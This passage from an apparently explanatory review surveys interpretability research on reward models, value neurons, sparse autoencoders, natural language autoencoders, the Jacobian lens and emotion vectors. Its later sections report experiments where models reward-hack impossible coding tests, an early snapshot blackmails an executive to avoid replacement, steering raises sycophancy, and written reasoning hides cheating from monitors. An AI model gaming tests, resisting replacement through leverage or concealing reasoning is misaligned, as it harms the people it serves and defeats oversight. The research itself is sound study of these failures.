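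Many tokens scored badly on both the "best" and "worst" questions, and a few scored well on both, including "depends" and "sonder" (the realisation that every passer-by has a life as vivid as one's own), so the two sets of scores weren't simply opposites. The models were also better at distinguishing among good answers than among bad ones. The team worries that this comes from asking people which reply is better and never which is worse. This matters because a reward model meant to prevent harm needs to make fine distinctions among bad replies.

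These rankings show biases in the training signal that would be hard to spot in the preference data. They are less informative about ordinary replies, because a stray piece of code is unlike almost anything people compared. However, the team did find similar biases in longer sequences of tokens.

These scores show even less about what goals a language model trained on them would have. Training applies the reward only to replies the model produces, so the low score for a piece of code has no effect if the model never gives that answer. The penalty for drifting from the starting model further weakens the reward's influence. A policy can also earn reward without pursuing what the reward model measures, as the coin-collecting agent did by running to the right. When Christian and colleagues examined the probabilities that fine-tuned language models gave to different answers, common openings such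 as "The" and "A" dominated, so the same method applied to a policy mostly picked up common patterns in English.

A language model can be good at judging answers it can't produce. Razin and colleagues trained implicit reward models to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, closed routes that visit every point in a network exactly once. Given a correct and an incorrect route, the models scored the correct one higher in 99.3% of test pairs. When used to generate routes, the same models never produced a correct one. So a reliable signal of quality inside a language model doesn't necessarily control what the model writes.

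### Value neurons

Xu and colleagues looked for value estimates inside the policy itself. Their main experiments use 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen-2.5 that other researchers had trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Xu and colleagues use "neuron" to mean a single entry in the residual stream.

Their *value probe* is a small two-layer network that takes the activations of one layer as input and estimates the chance that the model's answer will be right. They train it on many answers to minimize the reward prediction error, which is the difference between each estimate and the next, or between the last estimate and the actual reward. The loss for each answer is the sum of its squared errors, which is 0.09 + 0.36 + 0.04 = 0.49 in the earlier example of a dropped minus sign. The team preferred this method because a probe trained only on final results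 might rely on fixed properties of the question.

They then ranked the neurons by the total size of the weights connecting each one to the probe and removed the lowest-ranked. The remaining neurons, called *value neurons*, were less than 1% of the total (fewer than 36 out of 3,584 in the 7-billion-parameter model), and the probe did about as well with them alone.

In the main test, the value neurons predicted success before the model had written any of its answer. Their average AUROC across four models and two benchmarks was 0.67, where guessing scores 0.5. A linear probe on all the neurons scored 0.60, and asking the model how confident it was scored 0.52. The length of the question alone scored 0.62, and for the smallest model it beat the value neurons on both benchmarks. The comparison also slightly favours the value neurons, because Xu and colleagues report the level of pruning that worked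 best. By the end of an answer, the value neurons' AUROC was mostly above 0.8.

Value neurons seem to exist before reinforcement learning begins. The team selected the top 1% of neurons in the original Qwen-2.5-7B and in two models that different groups had trained from it. They measured the overlap between two sets as the number of neurons in both divided by the number in either. The original model's overlap was 0.28 with one trained model and 0.29 with the other, compared with 0.005 by chance. Much of what these neurons carry must therefore come from learning to predict text.

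### Removing the value neurons

To test whether the model depends on these neurons, the team set the top 1% to zero in one layer at a time and ran the 7-billion-parameter model on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. The unaltered model solved 75.2% of them. For comparison, the team also zeroed random neurons, neurons selected in the same way with a next-token probe, and neurons that score as important under Wanda, a standard pruning method.

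| Layer | Value neurons | Random neurons | Next-token neurons | Wanda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0% | 77.0% | 76.4% | 74.8% |
| 3 | 13.6% | 73.4% | 76.8% | 48.2% |
| 4 | 29.4% | 73.8% | 77.4% | 67.0% |
| 5 | 1.2% | 74.4% | 75.2% | 73.4% |

Zeroing the value neurons in layer 2 impaired reasoning more than factual recall. Accuracy fell from 93.0% to 52.8% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 82.2% to 66.2% on the science questions in ARC. Accuracy rose from 42.6% to 46.2% on one test of factual recall and fell from 27.2% to 24.2% on another.

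These few neurons clearly matter, but a model that solves 1.2% of problems may be damaged in general. The contrast with factual recall is some evidence against this. However, slight damage at every token would also hurt mathematics more, because a mathematics answer can run for thousands of tokens while a factual answer needs only a few. The team also reports this contrast only for layer 2, where mathematics performance fell least.

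Xu and colleagues describe the interventions as preliminary because the value neurons overlap with coordinates that have unusually large activations, and zeroing such coordinates might disrupt a model regardless of what they represent. As controls, they zeroed coordinates in layer 2 that earlier studies had identified as having extreme values or unusual influence. The most damaging control cut accuracy on MATH500 by 9.4 points, compared with 38.2 points for the value neurons. This makes large activations a less likely explanation for the drop, at least in this layer, but the team still lists them as a possible confound. The team also hasn't established how much the selection of neurons would change if the probe were trained on a different set of answers.

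A more direct test would raise or lower the estimate without destroying it. If the neurons encode an estimate of success that the model uses, lowering it might make the model abandon a correct approach or express more doubt. Xu and colleagues suggest this kind of steering as a next step.

### Neurons that track surprises

The same study looks for *dopamine neurons*, named after the cells that signal reward prediction errors in animals' brains. To measure whether each part of an answer made success more or less likely, the researchers split answers into paragraphs, had the model complete the answer several times from the end of each paragraph, and counted how often it succeeded. If eight of ten completions succeed when started just before a paragraph and two of ten succeed when started just after it, the paragraph's prediction error is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6.

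They trained a second probe to predict these changes from the activations in each paragraph, using only changes larger than 0.3 in either direction. A small share of the neurons was again enough. In the examples they show, one neuron in layer 5 peaks when the model finds a key step and dips when it makes a mistake. The relationship is much looser over the whole test set, where the rank correlation between predicted and measured changes averaged 0.28 across layers. It fell to 0.15 when the team included changes as small as 0.1.

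Even so, the signal helped models solve more math problems. The team had a model write four candidate paragraphs at each step and kept the one that the dopamine probe scored highest. Averaged over three models, this method solved 72.3% of MATH500, compared with 66.1% for choosing at random and 67.3% for asking the model how likely each candidate was to be correct. The probe beat the best alternative for each model by 0.9, 4.0 and 0.4 points, so most of that lead came from one model. It also raised accuracy on GSM8K, a different set of problems, from 90.7% with random choices to 94.4%.

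### Is expected correctness a reward?

These models received reward for correct answers, so predicting correctness also meant predicting reward. "Value" is therefore a fair name in the technical sense, but the experiments can't distinguish an estimate of reward from a judgment about how hard the question is. The overlap with the original model favours the second interpretation, because a model that has never received a reward can still learn from text which problems people tend to get wrong.

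One could separate reward prediction from confidence by training a model on a reward that conflicts with correctness, for example one that gives a high score to a particular wrong answer. If the value neurons came to predict the reward, their name would be accurate. If they kept predicting correctness, "confidence" would describe them better. Neither result would show that the model wants whatever the neurons predict, because a model could predict a reward without trying to get it.

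Earlier work found something closer to a response to reward itself. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (2024), Demircan and colleagues gave Llama 3 70B simple reinforcement learning problems in its prompt, so the model could read which choices had earned rewards. They found autoencoder features that closely matched the TD errors and intervened on them to check that the model used them. Because the rewards were part of the text, there is less doubt that the features concerned reward. But these rewards were points in a puzzle and played no part in the model's own training, so the model may track them the way it would track a chess position.

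### Good reasoning or a finished answer

A probe that separates rewarded from unrewarded answers may be detecting something much simpler than the quality of the reasoning. Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) found this problem in their own method, as they report in *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*. They took 1,000 high-reward and 1,000 low-reward answers from a public collection of reinforcement learning data and trained an autoencoder on the activations these answers produced in Llama-3.1-8B. They hoped its features would show what good reasoning looks like inside the model.

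The team used the silhouette score to measure how well the features separated the two groups. The score is near 0 when two groups are mixed together and near 1 when they form tight, distant clusters. It was 0.79 for features the team had selected because they separated the groups, but 0.005 for all 16,384 features. An autoencoder that other researchers had trained on ordinary text didn't separate the groups at all.

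Nagilla and colleagues then tried to tell the groups apart without looking inside the model. A simple classifier that counted words and phrases had an AUROC of 0.83 in cross-validation and 0.75 on held-out answers. Another scored 0.70 using only the answer's length, whether the reasoning section ended properly, and whether a final answer appeared in a box. Of the high-reward answers, 99% contained a boxed answer, compared with 69% of the low-reward ones. They conclude that their features mostly reflect whether the model finished its solution.

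That may be slightly too specific. The word-counting classifier still scored 0.83 after they removed the phrases that mark a final answer, so other features of the wording must also distinguish the groups. The score of 0.70 also varied widely between splits of the data. But they are right that if a classifier can sort the answers from the text alone, sorting them by activations is weak evidence that the activations represent good reasoning.

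The confound can't explain how the value neurons predict success before the answer begins, although question length could be a similar confound there. It could partly explain why they predict better at the end of an answer, when the model has either reached a conclusion or failed to. It is less likely to affect the dopamine probe, because the probe scores changes between paragraphs and helped to choose among candidates for the same step. SARM's calculation feature involves boxed answers, so it needs checking against a simple description of the text.

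### Sparse autoencoders against simple probes

Much of this work depends on sparse autoencoders, but in 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that these did worse than simpler tools at the practical task of detecting harmful intent in users' requests. Some of the requests were disguised by jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safety training. The researchers trained detectors on 4,046 examples, using activations from a Gemma 2 model with 9 billion parameters, and tested them on 3,850 requests from other datasets with unfamiliar jailbreaks. They had expected detectors built on a few autoencoder features to handle the unfamiliar requests best, because using so few features would leave less room to learn accidental patterns.

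Instead, an ordinary linear probe did better than the autoencoder features, with an AUROC of 1.0 on the training data and 0.999 on the unfamiliar requests. No single autoencoder feature could fit even the training data. About twenty features together could, but they did clearly worse than the probe on the unfamiliar requests. Further training of the autoencoder on chat data closed only about half the gap. When the team trained linear probes on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations, AUROC on the unfamiliar requests fell by 0.04 to 0.05, so the autoencoder was discarding some of the relevant information.

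The autoencoder's features did help Smith and colleagues notice that only the harmless examples contained questions, so a detector could have succeeded by looking for question marks. The team fixed the data, which probably helped the linear probe too. They were unsure why the features did badly. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of the concepts that the model uses, or the autoencoder may have failed to learn those concepts. The team made research on autoencoders a lower priority but didn't call them useless.

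Other tests gave similar results. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) found that simple methods could match autoencoders even on tasks where autoencoders had looked promising, such as spotting poor-quality data. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) tested autoencoders on artificial activations built from known features. Three of the four leading kinds recovered only 7% to 9% of those features, although they accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations. An autoencoder can thus reproduce activations fairly well while breaking them into the wrong features.

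These results are more of a problem for SAFER than for SARM. SARM computes its score from the features, so its list of contributions is complete even if some feature descriptions are wrong. SAFER uses features to explain a reward model that works without them, so it could easily miss whatever the autoencoder failed to find. The value and dopamine neurons were found with probes, so the findings about autoencoders don't apply to them.

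In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) announced that the DeepMind team had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. The team would instead choose practical problems, measure progress on them, and try the simplest methods first, such as prompting, probing and reading a model's written reasoning. A critical reply, *the pragmatic interpretability trap*, objects that research will then continue as long as it beats baselines, whether or not it produces any understanding. The value neurons lend this objection some support, because they predict success better than most of the alternatives but would do so equally well whether they encoded expected reward or the difficulty of the question.

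## Translating a language model's internal states into words

Probes find only what researchers think to look for, and sparse autoencoders produce features that people still have to interpret. Researchers have therefore built tools that turn activations directly into words.

### Asking questions about an activation

The earlier tools of this kind answer questions about a model's activations. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one that Pan and colleagues trained using a method called LatentQA. Pan's team used conversations in which an opening instruction set some property of what followed, such as that the assistant would talk about quantum mechanics. They trained a second language model to answer questions about activations from these conversations, using the instructions to determine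 the correct answers. Karvonen and colleagues call such models *activation oracles* and found that they perform better after more general training in turning activations into text.

This training covers only things that researchers can already find out in some other way. An oracle can also guess the answer from the question and make little use of the activation, for example when an investigator asks whether the model thinks the user is Russian. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, simple rewordings of a question shifted the scores by about 10%. One oracle, asked about a response on bypassing electronic locks, invented a story about memorable brand names. The team trained on a single narrow dataset, which probably made both problems worse.

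### A round trip through text

A *natural language autoencoder* (NLA) uses two models and needs no questions or known answers. The *verbalizer* turns an activation into text, and the *reconstructor* turns the text back into an activation. The reconstructor receives only the text, so if its output is close to the original activation, the text must have carried much of the activation's information.

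Both models start as copies of the language model under study. The researchers record an activation from one layer of that model, usually about two-thirds of the way through, and put it into the verbalizer's prompt where the numbers for a word would normally go. The verbalizer writes a few short paragraphs. The reconstructor reads them and outputs its estimate of the activation. The *reconstruction loss* is the average squared distance between the original activation h and the estimate ĥ:

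loss = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

To make this number easier to interpret, the team compares it with the loss from always guessing the average activation. If guessing the average gives a loss of 0.5 and the NLA gives 0.15, the NLA explains 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7 of the variance.

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, because the researchers have the activation it should output. The verbalizer is trained with reinforcement learning. It writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training raises the probability of the ones that led to better reconstructions. So this tool for reading a model's states has its own reward function, which doesn't directly reward true or clear descriptions.

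Two copies of a capable model might therefore develop a code that people can't read. In some early runs, the descriptions turned into garbled text while the reconstructions kept improving. The team avoided this with a *warm start*. Claude Opus 4.5 read passages that broke off at random points and summarized what a language model would be using there to predict the next words. The team then trained the verbalizer to produce each summary from the matching activation, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the summary. After this training, the reconstructions typically explained 0.3 to 0.4 of the variance in the activations. Reinforcement learning, with a drift penalty like the one used in training on human preferences, raised the figure to between 0.6 and 0.8.

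The researchers checked the descriptions for a hidden code by paraphrasing them, shuffling their points, and translating them into French before giving them to the reconstructor. The variance explained fell only slightly, so the reconstructor seems to rely on what the words mean.

However, the warm start introduces unknown biases, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge. Opus wrote its summaries from the text, without the activations, so the verbalizer first learned to reproduce another language model's guesses about what an activation contains. The summaries' style, short paragraphs with bold headings, persisted through all the later training, and some of those guesses may have persisted too.

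### Invented details

NLA descriptions often contain false claims. In one example from Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the model was reading a line of verse about a carrot, and the description quoted the words "Wearing my white jacket", which appeared nowhere in the text. In another, the model was reading a passage on Korean historical records, and the description named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention.

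Most errors in NLA descriptions get the subject right but the details wrong. The team used Claude Haiku 4.5 to compare the descriptions' claims with the original text. Claims about themes were right more often than claims about names or quotations. Claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true. On average, deleting a true claim worsened the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether any single claim was true.

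The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, even as the reconstructions improved. This makes sense if a wrong detail on the right theme helps the reconstructor nearly as much as a correct one. So even if an NLA explains 70% of the variance, fewer than 70% of its claims may be true.

These checks only cover claims about the text. The claims that matter most to an investigator, such as that the model suspects a trick, can't be checked against the text. The verbalizer is also a capable language model, so it might infer suspicion from an activation that encodes only the features that would make a reader suspicious. Anthropic recommends reading the descriptions for their themes and confirming anything important by another method, and its auditors already use NLAs this way when they test new models. The verbalizer writes hundreds of tokens for every activation, so describing every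 token of a long transcript is impractical, and auditors have to choose which ones to examine.

### Editing a planned rhyme

Researchers can also test a description by editing it and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes to match. In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic found that Claude 3.5 Haiku's internal states represent possible rhymes before it starts a line of verse. After "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit", a word its internal state already represented at the line break. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the experiment with the newer Claude Opus 4.6. Their NLA's descriptions of the activation at the line break repeatedly mentioned a rabbit, along with the rhyme "habit".

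The team rewrote one description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and subtracted one result from the other, which gave a direction Δ from the rabbit plan to the mouse plan. They then steered the model along that direction at the line break only:

new h = h + α × ‖h‖ × Δ/‖Δ‖

The last factor is a unit vector in the direction of the edit, and α sets the size of the step relative to the activation. Once α reached 0.5, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. But the edit worked only about half the time, and some of the lines were incoherent, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

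Subtracting the two reconstructions cancels many of the errors they share. When the team instead replaced the whole activation with the edited reconstruction, Opus 4.6 didn't change its rhyme. The same replacement worked consistently on Haiku 3.5, using an NLA trained on the layer where Lindsey's team had located the plan. A description from the wrong layer may be accurate and still have little to do with what the model does next.

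A simpler explanation for the successful edits is that the new description contained the word "mouse", so the steering direction may just have made that word more likely, whether or not the model had a plan.

### Turning a reward into a penalty

The team's other experiment avoids this problem. A user asks for a random odd number between 0 and 100, but the system prompt (the instructions a model receives before the conversation) contains a one-line reward function that gives a reward of 0.2 for an even number. Højmark and colleagues observed o3 in the same kind of conflict. Without the system prompt, Opus 4.6 always gave an odd number. With it, the model almost always gave an even one, such as 42, and never mentioned the reward. But the NLA's descriptions indicated that the model had registered that even numbers are rewarded, suspected a test, and was still considering both kinds of answer.

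The model strongly encoded the reward at the closing ">" of the reward function's tag. The researchers took the NLA's description of the activation there and changed "reward" to "penalty". They turned this edit into a steering direction, averaged it over five descriptions, and added it only at that token. The model then gave odd answers much more often than it did when steered in a random direction, and every answer was still a number.

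This is better evidence than the rhyme because the edited description contains no odd number for the steering to promote. The word "penalty" could therefore affect the answer only if the model combined it with the rest of the situation. So the NLA seems to have found a representation of what will be rewarded, and the model's choice seems to depend on it.

It is less clear that the model came to believe in a penalty. Opus 4.6 also gives odd numbers when it has no reward function to read, so a direction that only obscured the rule would have had the same effect. The comparison with a random direction doesn't rule out this explanation. In a better test, the user would ask for any number. If the model then avoided even numbers, the edit would have reversed the rule rather than just erased it.

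The behaviour also changed with small details of the prompt and with the size of the stated reward, and the team had trouble reproducing it through Anthropic's public interface. The reward was a line of text in a prompt, so the experiment doesn't show that Opus 4.6 represents the rewards used to train it.

### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026, Anthropic published the *Jacobian lens*, or J-lens, a tool that uses much less compute and produces a list of words (Gurnee et al., 2026, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*).

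It improves on an older method called the logit lens. A language model's last step is to multiply its final activation by a matrix W, which gives a score for every token in its vocabulary. The logit lens applies this step to an activation from an earlier layer, as if the remaining layers did nothing. This works fairly well near the end of the network but often produces nonsense at earlier layers, because the layers that follow change how the network encodes information.

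The J-lens includes an estimate of what those layers do. The researchers calculate how a tiny change to the activation at layer ℓ and position t would change the final activation at the same position and at every later position t′. They average the results over positions and over a thousand passages of ordinary text:

J = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t), for t′ ≥ t

lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J · h))

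Here ∂ marks a rate of change, so J is a table of average rates, and norm is the model's usual rescaling step, which this example ignores. Suppose that moving an activation by 0.01 in some direction raises the score for "spider" by 0.02 in one passage and by 0.04 in another. The rates are 2 and 4, and their average is 3. An activation that extends 0.5 in that direction adds 1.5 to the score for "spider". Sorting the scores for all the tokens gives a ranked list of the words the activation makes the model more likely to say, now or later. Because the rates are averaged across passages, a direction that promotes "spider" in only one unusual passage adds little to its score.

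*J-Space* (2026), an article on the AI platform Hugging Face, compares the two lenses on a small Google model, Gemma 3 4B, as it reads "the animal that spins webs has". With the logit lens, "spider" appears only after layer 26 of 34. With the J-lens, "spiders" is the top-ranked word in layers 22 to 24, and body parts such as "legs" and "claws" replace it at layer 25. The model seems to represent the animal first and then its anatomy.

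Gurnee and colleagues tested whether Claude Sonnet 4.5, the main model they studied, uses such intermediate steps. Each token has its own direction in the activations, called its J-lens vector. In a prompt asking how many legs the animal that spins webs has, they swapped the amounts of the "spider" and "ant" vectors in the activations and changed nothing else. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions that require an unstated intermediate step, swapping the intermediate produced the answer that matched the new one 70% of the time on Sonnet 4.5 and 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5.

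The lens also supports the finding about rhymes. After the line "The soldier marched into the night", it showed "fight" before Sonnet 4.5 had begun the next line. When the team replaced "fight" with "light" in the model's internal state, the ending changed from "coming fight" to "morning light". The edit also changed the word before the rhyme, which is hard to explain if it only made the model more likely to say "light".

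Another experiment comes closer to reward. The prompt listed some past choices between A and B, ending with A, and told the model that the latest outcome had made it happy or sad. The model then had to repeat A or switch to B. At the end of the prompt, the lens showed words like "repeat" after a happy outcome and "switch" after a sad one, and swapping them reversed the model's choice in both cases. The lens had shown the model's decision to repeat or switch one step before the model converted it into A or B.

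### A small part of the activation with a large effect

There are more J-lens vectors than numbers in an activation, so almost any activation could be written as a mixture of enough of them. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the *J-space* as the set of activations that are sums of a small number of J-lens vectors, usually no more than 25, each multiplied by a positive number. The J-space part of an activation is the nearest point in that set.

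After subtracting what the same number of random directions would explain, this part never accounts for more than 10% of the variance in the model's activations. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes it as less than a tenth of the model's internal activity. *J-Space* points out that this isn't the same as a tenth of the model's dimensions or information.

To test how much the small J-space part of a representation does, the team represented concepts without using the lens, for instance by averaging activations from prompts that imply the same country. They then split each representation into its J-space part and the remainder, and swapped one part at a time. In one task, the model had to think of something, such as a sport, and name it. In the other, it had to answer questions with an unstated intermediate step.

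| What the team exchanged | New item among the model's top five answers | New intermediate determines the answer |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part of the concept | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder of the concept | 5% | 28% |

The J-space part held only 6–7% of the variance of the concepts in the naming task and 10–15% in the reasoning task. The naming result isn't very surprising, since the team had chosen the J-lens vectors for their effect on what the model says, but the reasoning result is more impressive. Even the remainder's 28% fell to 6% when the researchers stopped the rest of the network from copying the new concept back into the J-space.

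These results are also a reason for caution about NLAs. If a tenth of the variance can account for most of the effect on an answer, a description that accounts for 70% of the variance might still leave out the part that most affects the answer.

### Suppressing the J-space

The team next removed the ten most active J-lens directions at every token, over a range of layers. They kept the directions for words the model was about to produce, so that the removal would disrupt its reasoning and not just its output. Sonnet 4.5 still wrote fluently and did about as well as before at answering multiple-choice questions, judging whether a text was positive or negative, and finding answers in a passage.

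When the team removed the directions over the widest range of layers, accuracy on the questions with an unstated step fell to nearly zero. The model's summaries, translations, analogies and sonnets became worse than those of an intact Haiku 4.5. Performance on school mathematics fell much less when the model could write out its working than when it had to answer at once. Written steps apparently replace some of what the model would otherwise have to keep in the J-space.

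In a more precise experiment, researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. When asked which language the passage was in, the model answered French. When asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, its answer before the change. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote in good Spanish. The model evidently holds the same fact in more than one form, and the J-lens reads only the form the model uses for reporting and deliberate inference.

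### States without a word

The J-lens can miss information that a model uses to predict text, which is a serious limitation for anyone interested in predictive states. Sonnet 4.5 can continue a text with lines of roughly equal width and break its own lines in the right places, so it must keep track of how many characters it has used. Yet no numbers appear in the J-lens while it does this, so someone relying on the lens would conclude that the model wasn't counting. Replacing counts in the forties with counts in the sixties doesn't move the line break either. When researchers asked the model how long a line was, numbers did appear, and the same replacement changed its answer from 46 to 65.

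The lens has other limitations. It can identify only concepts that have a single token, so the idea of a prompt injection (an instruction hidden in material the model reads) appears as the separate words "prompt" and "injection". In about the first third of the layers, the lists are mostly noise. Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether those layers contain nothing the model could put into words or whether the lens misreads them. Some lists from later layers also make no sense.

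The lens's list of words also doesn't show how the words fit together, which is the problem Chalmers raised with "kill" and "humans". An NLA can write "the model suspects that the user is lying", but the connection may be made up. Both tools seem poorly suited to describing a value estimate, which is a matter of degree, because a word like "likely" could describe a chance of success of 0.6 or 0.9.

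Some internal states may be impossible to put into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues mention models with a planted backdoor, a hidden trigger that sets off unusual behaviour. Such a model may be unable to name its trigger even when other methods can detect it, and the researchers are unsure whether an NLA would find it.

### Is the J-space a workspace?

The title of Gurnee and colleagues' paper refers to global workspace theory. According to this theory, most of the brain's work takes place in specialised systems running in parallel, and information becomes conscious when it enters a small shared workspace that all of them can read. Gurnee and colleagues compare the J-space with such a workspace in function and structure, but take no position on whether Claude has experiences.

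*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) collects responses from outside experts invited by Anthropic. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop global workspace theory, called the result a landmark but had several objections. The first draft of the paper hadn't shown ignition, their term for how a stimulus enters the brain's workspace either suddenly and completely or not at all. Its estimate of 25 active concepts also seemed too high to them, since people can hold only three or four items in working memory.

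Anthropic's team ran new experiments in reply. They replaced the name of a country in sentences like "My sister has always wanted to visit ___" with a numerical blend of two countries. In the early layers, the activation shifted gradually as the blend changed, but from just over a third of the way through the network, it settled near one country or the other. To measure capacity, they gave the model long lists of unrelated words and found only about six of the words in the J-space at a time, and one or two in any single layer. The 25 active vectors often stand for aspects of the same idea.

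Dehaene and Naccache accept that this suggests a limited capacity, but they aren't sure its limits resemble human ones. Brain activity circulates in loops and continues without any input, whereas a transformer passes information through its layers once for each token. Unlike a person, Claude also has no body and no lasting memory of its conversations. Gurnee and colleagues reply that a stack of layers can substitute for a loop for a limited number of steps, and that the model can extend its reasoning by writing text and reading it back.

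In the same commentary, Patrick Butlin and three other researchers on AI consciousness accept that some of the model's representations are unusually available for reasoning and report, but they aren't convinced that these form a single system. The lens selects directions that influence what the model says, so we should expect many parts of the network to respond to them. Several unrelated mechanisms could each use such directions. If they do, an investigator who has checked the lens on arithmetic can't assume that it will be equally reliable on deception.

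Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind finds the evidence for some kind of working memory overwhelming, but cares little whether the J-space should be called a workspace. Nanda and two junior researchers built a J-lens for Qwen 3.6 27B, an open Chinese model, from only 25 short passages. They reproduced several of the findings, including those on translation between languages, though some effects were weak.

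Qwen's vocabulary includes single Chinese tokens for phrases such as "what does this mean", and their lens showed these tokens when the model read puns, crossword clues and other ambiguous sentences. Nanda suspects that models with mostly English vocabularies have similar states, which the lens can't show because no single token expresses them.

The results on hidden reasoning replicated less well. On questions with an unstated intermediate step, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate step. Editing "France" may therefore change the answer only because its vector resembles the one for "Paris". Gurnee and colleagues had addressed this possibility on Sonnet 4.5 by showing that swapping the intermediate step takes effect in earlier layers than swapping the answer. The experiments on rhymes and arithmetic failed altogether on Qwen. Nanda blames either mistakes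 in the replication or the weaker model, and still expects the lens to be useful, mainly for suggesting hypotheses that investigators can check by other means.

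## Experiments on emotion concepts and character in language models

The maze-solving network learned only from reward, so its motives may come entirely from that numerical signal. Emotions and stories may also shape a language model's motives, because it spends most of its training predicting human writing. An angry customer writes a different message from a satisfied one, so representing anger can help a model predict both. Researchers can test whether such representations also affect what the model does as an assistant.

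### Finding directions for emotions

Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) studies Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers listed 171 emotion words, such as "happy", "afraid" and "brooding", and asked the model to write short stories in which characters experience each emotion. They then ran the stories back through the model, recorded its activations, and used them to find a characteristic direction for each emotion, which they call an *emotion vector*.

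Van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, reconstructed the method to try it on two small open models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. They used nine stories per emotion, none of which was supposed to name the emotion. Averaging a model's activations over all the tokens in those stories gives a vector u, but u also reflects things that any story would contain, such as ordinary grammar. The team therefore found the main directions p₁, p₂, … along which activations vary in 40 neutral texts, keeping enough of them to explain half the variance, and subtracted the part of u that lies along them:

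v = u − Σ (u · pₖ) pₖ

Suppose an activation had only two numbers, the vector u for "afraid" was (3, 4), and neutral texts varied only in the first number. Subtracting (3, 0) from u would then leave (0, 4) as the emotion vector.

The 171 vectors differ most along a dimension that matches human ratings of how pleasant each emotion is, with a correlation of 0.81 in Sonnet 4.5 and up to 0.76 and 0.83 in the best layers of the open models. The second main dimension matches ratings of arousal, or how agitated the emotion is, with a correlation of 0.66 in Sonnet 4.5. In the open models, the arousal correlation reached 0.45 with stories that Gemma wrote but only 0.21 with stories that Apertus wrote, so it depends on the choice of stories. Van der Ben and colleagues did no steering, so their results don't show that the open models use these directions.

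### Checking the directions in new contexts

A vector that came from stories might respond only to emotional wording. Anthropic's team checked that each vector was most active on passages about the right emotion in a large collection of other documents, but this doesn't rule out that possibility. A better test used prompts in which a user reports having taken some Tylenol and asks for advice, and varied only the dose. As the dose increased to life-threatening levels, the "afraid" vector became more active just before the model's reply, and the "calm" vector became less active. Since the rest of the wording stayed the same, the vectors must have been responding to what the dose implied.

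The team also listed 64 activities, from being trusted with something important to helping someone defraud elderly people, and asked the model to choose between two at a time. The model tended to prefer activities that activated vectors for pleasant emotions. Adding one of these vectors while the model read an option made the model more likely to choose it.

The vectors influence stated preferences, but it is less clear that they do so as emotions. Adding "happy" might only mark an option as good. The link with pleasantness also seems weaker in some other models. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026) reports that the system card (the safety report that accompanies a release) for the later Claude Mythos Preview compared emotion activity on the tasks that several models preferred. Across those models, preference correlated with arousal at 0.35 to 0.43 but with pleasantness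 at only −0.14 to 0.22. Anthropic concluded that the vectors tracked engagement more than enjoyment.

### Cheating on impossible tasks

The experiment most relevant to reward used coding tasks that no honest solution could pass. In one, the model had to write a function that adds up a list of numbers within an impossibly short time. Its first solution was correct but too slow. It then found that all the test lists had a mathematical property that allowed a shortcut, and it used the shortcut. This was reward hacking, because the resulting program passed the tests but didn't work for lists in general.

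Activation of the "desperate" vector was low during the first attempt, rose after each failure, and spiked when the model considered cheating. It fell once the shortcut passed the tests. To find out whether the vector contributed to the cheating, the researchers steered the model on a set of similar tasks. Adding the "desperate" vector increased the rate of reward hacking, and adding the "calm" vector reduced it.

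Subtracting "calm" also increased cheating, and the model's text included outbursts in capital letters, questions about whether it was supposed to cheat, and celebrations when the tests passed. Adding "desperate" increased cheating just as much, but the written reasoning was sometimes composed and methodical. Someone who monitored only that reasoning for signs of distress would have missed these cases.

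The team found a similar effect on blackmail in an early, unreleased snapshot of Sonnet 4.5. In the test, the model plays a company's email assistant and learns that it is about to be replaced and that the executive responsible is having an affair. Without steering, the snapshot blackmailed the executive 22% of the time. Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, give a rate of 72% with steering towards "desperate" and away from "calm", and 0% with steering the other way. The released version of Sonnet 4.5 rarely resorts to blackmail.

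A moderate amount of "anger" also increased blackmail, but with a large amount the model told the whole company about the affair and so lost its leverage. A reader would expect roughly this of a furious character, but it is hard to explain if steering just makes the model behave worse in general. The Transmitter's *What can AI teach us about emotions* reports that activating "happy", "loving" and "calm" made the model more sycophantic, so "calm" does not simply make the model safer.

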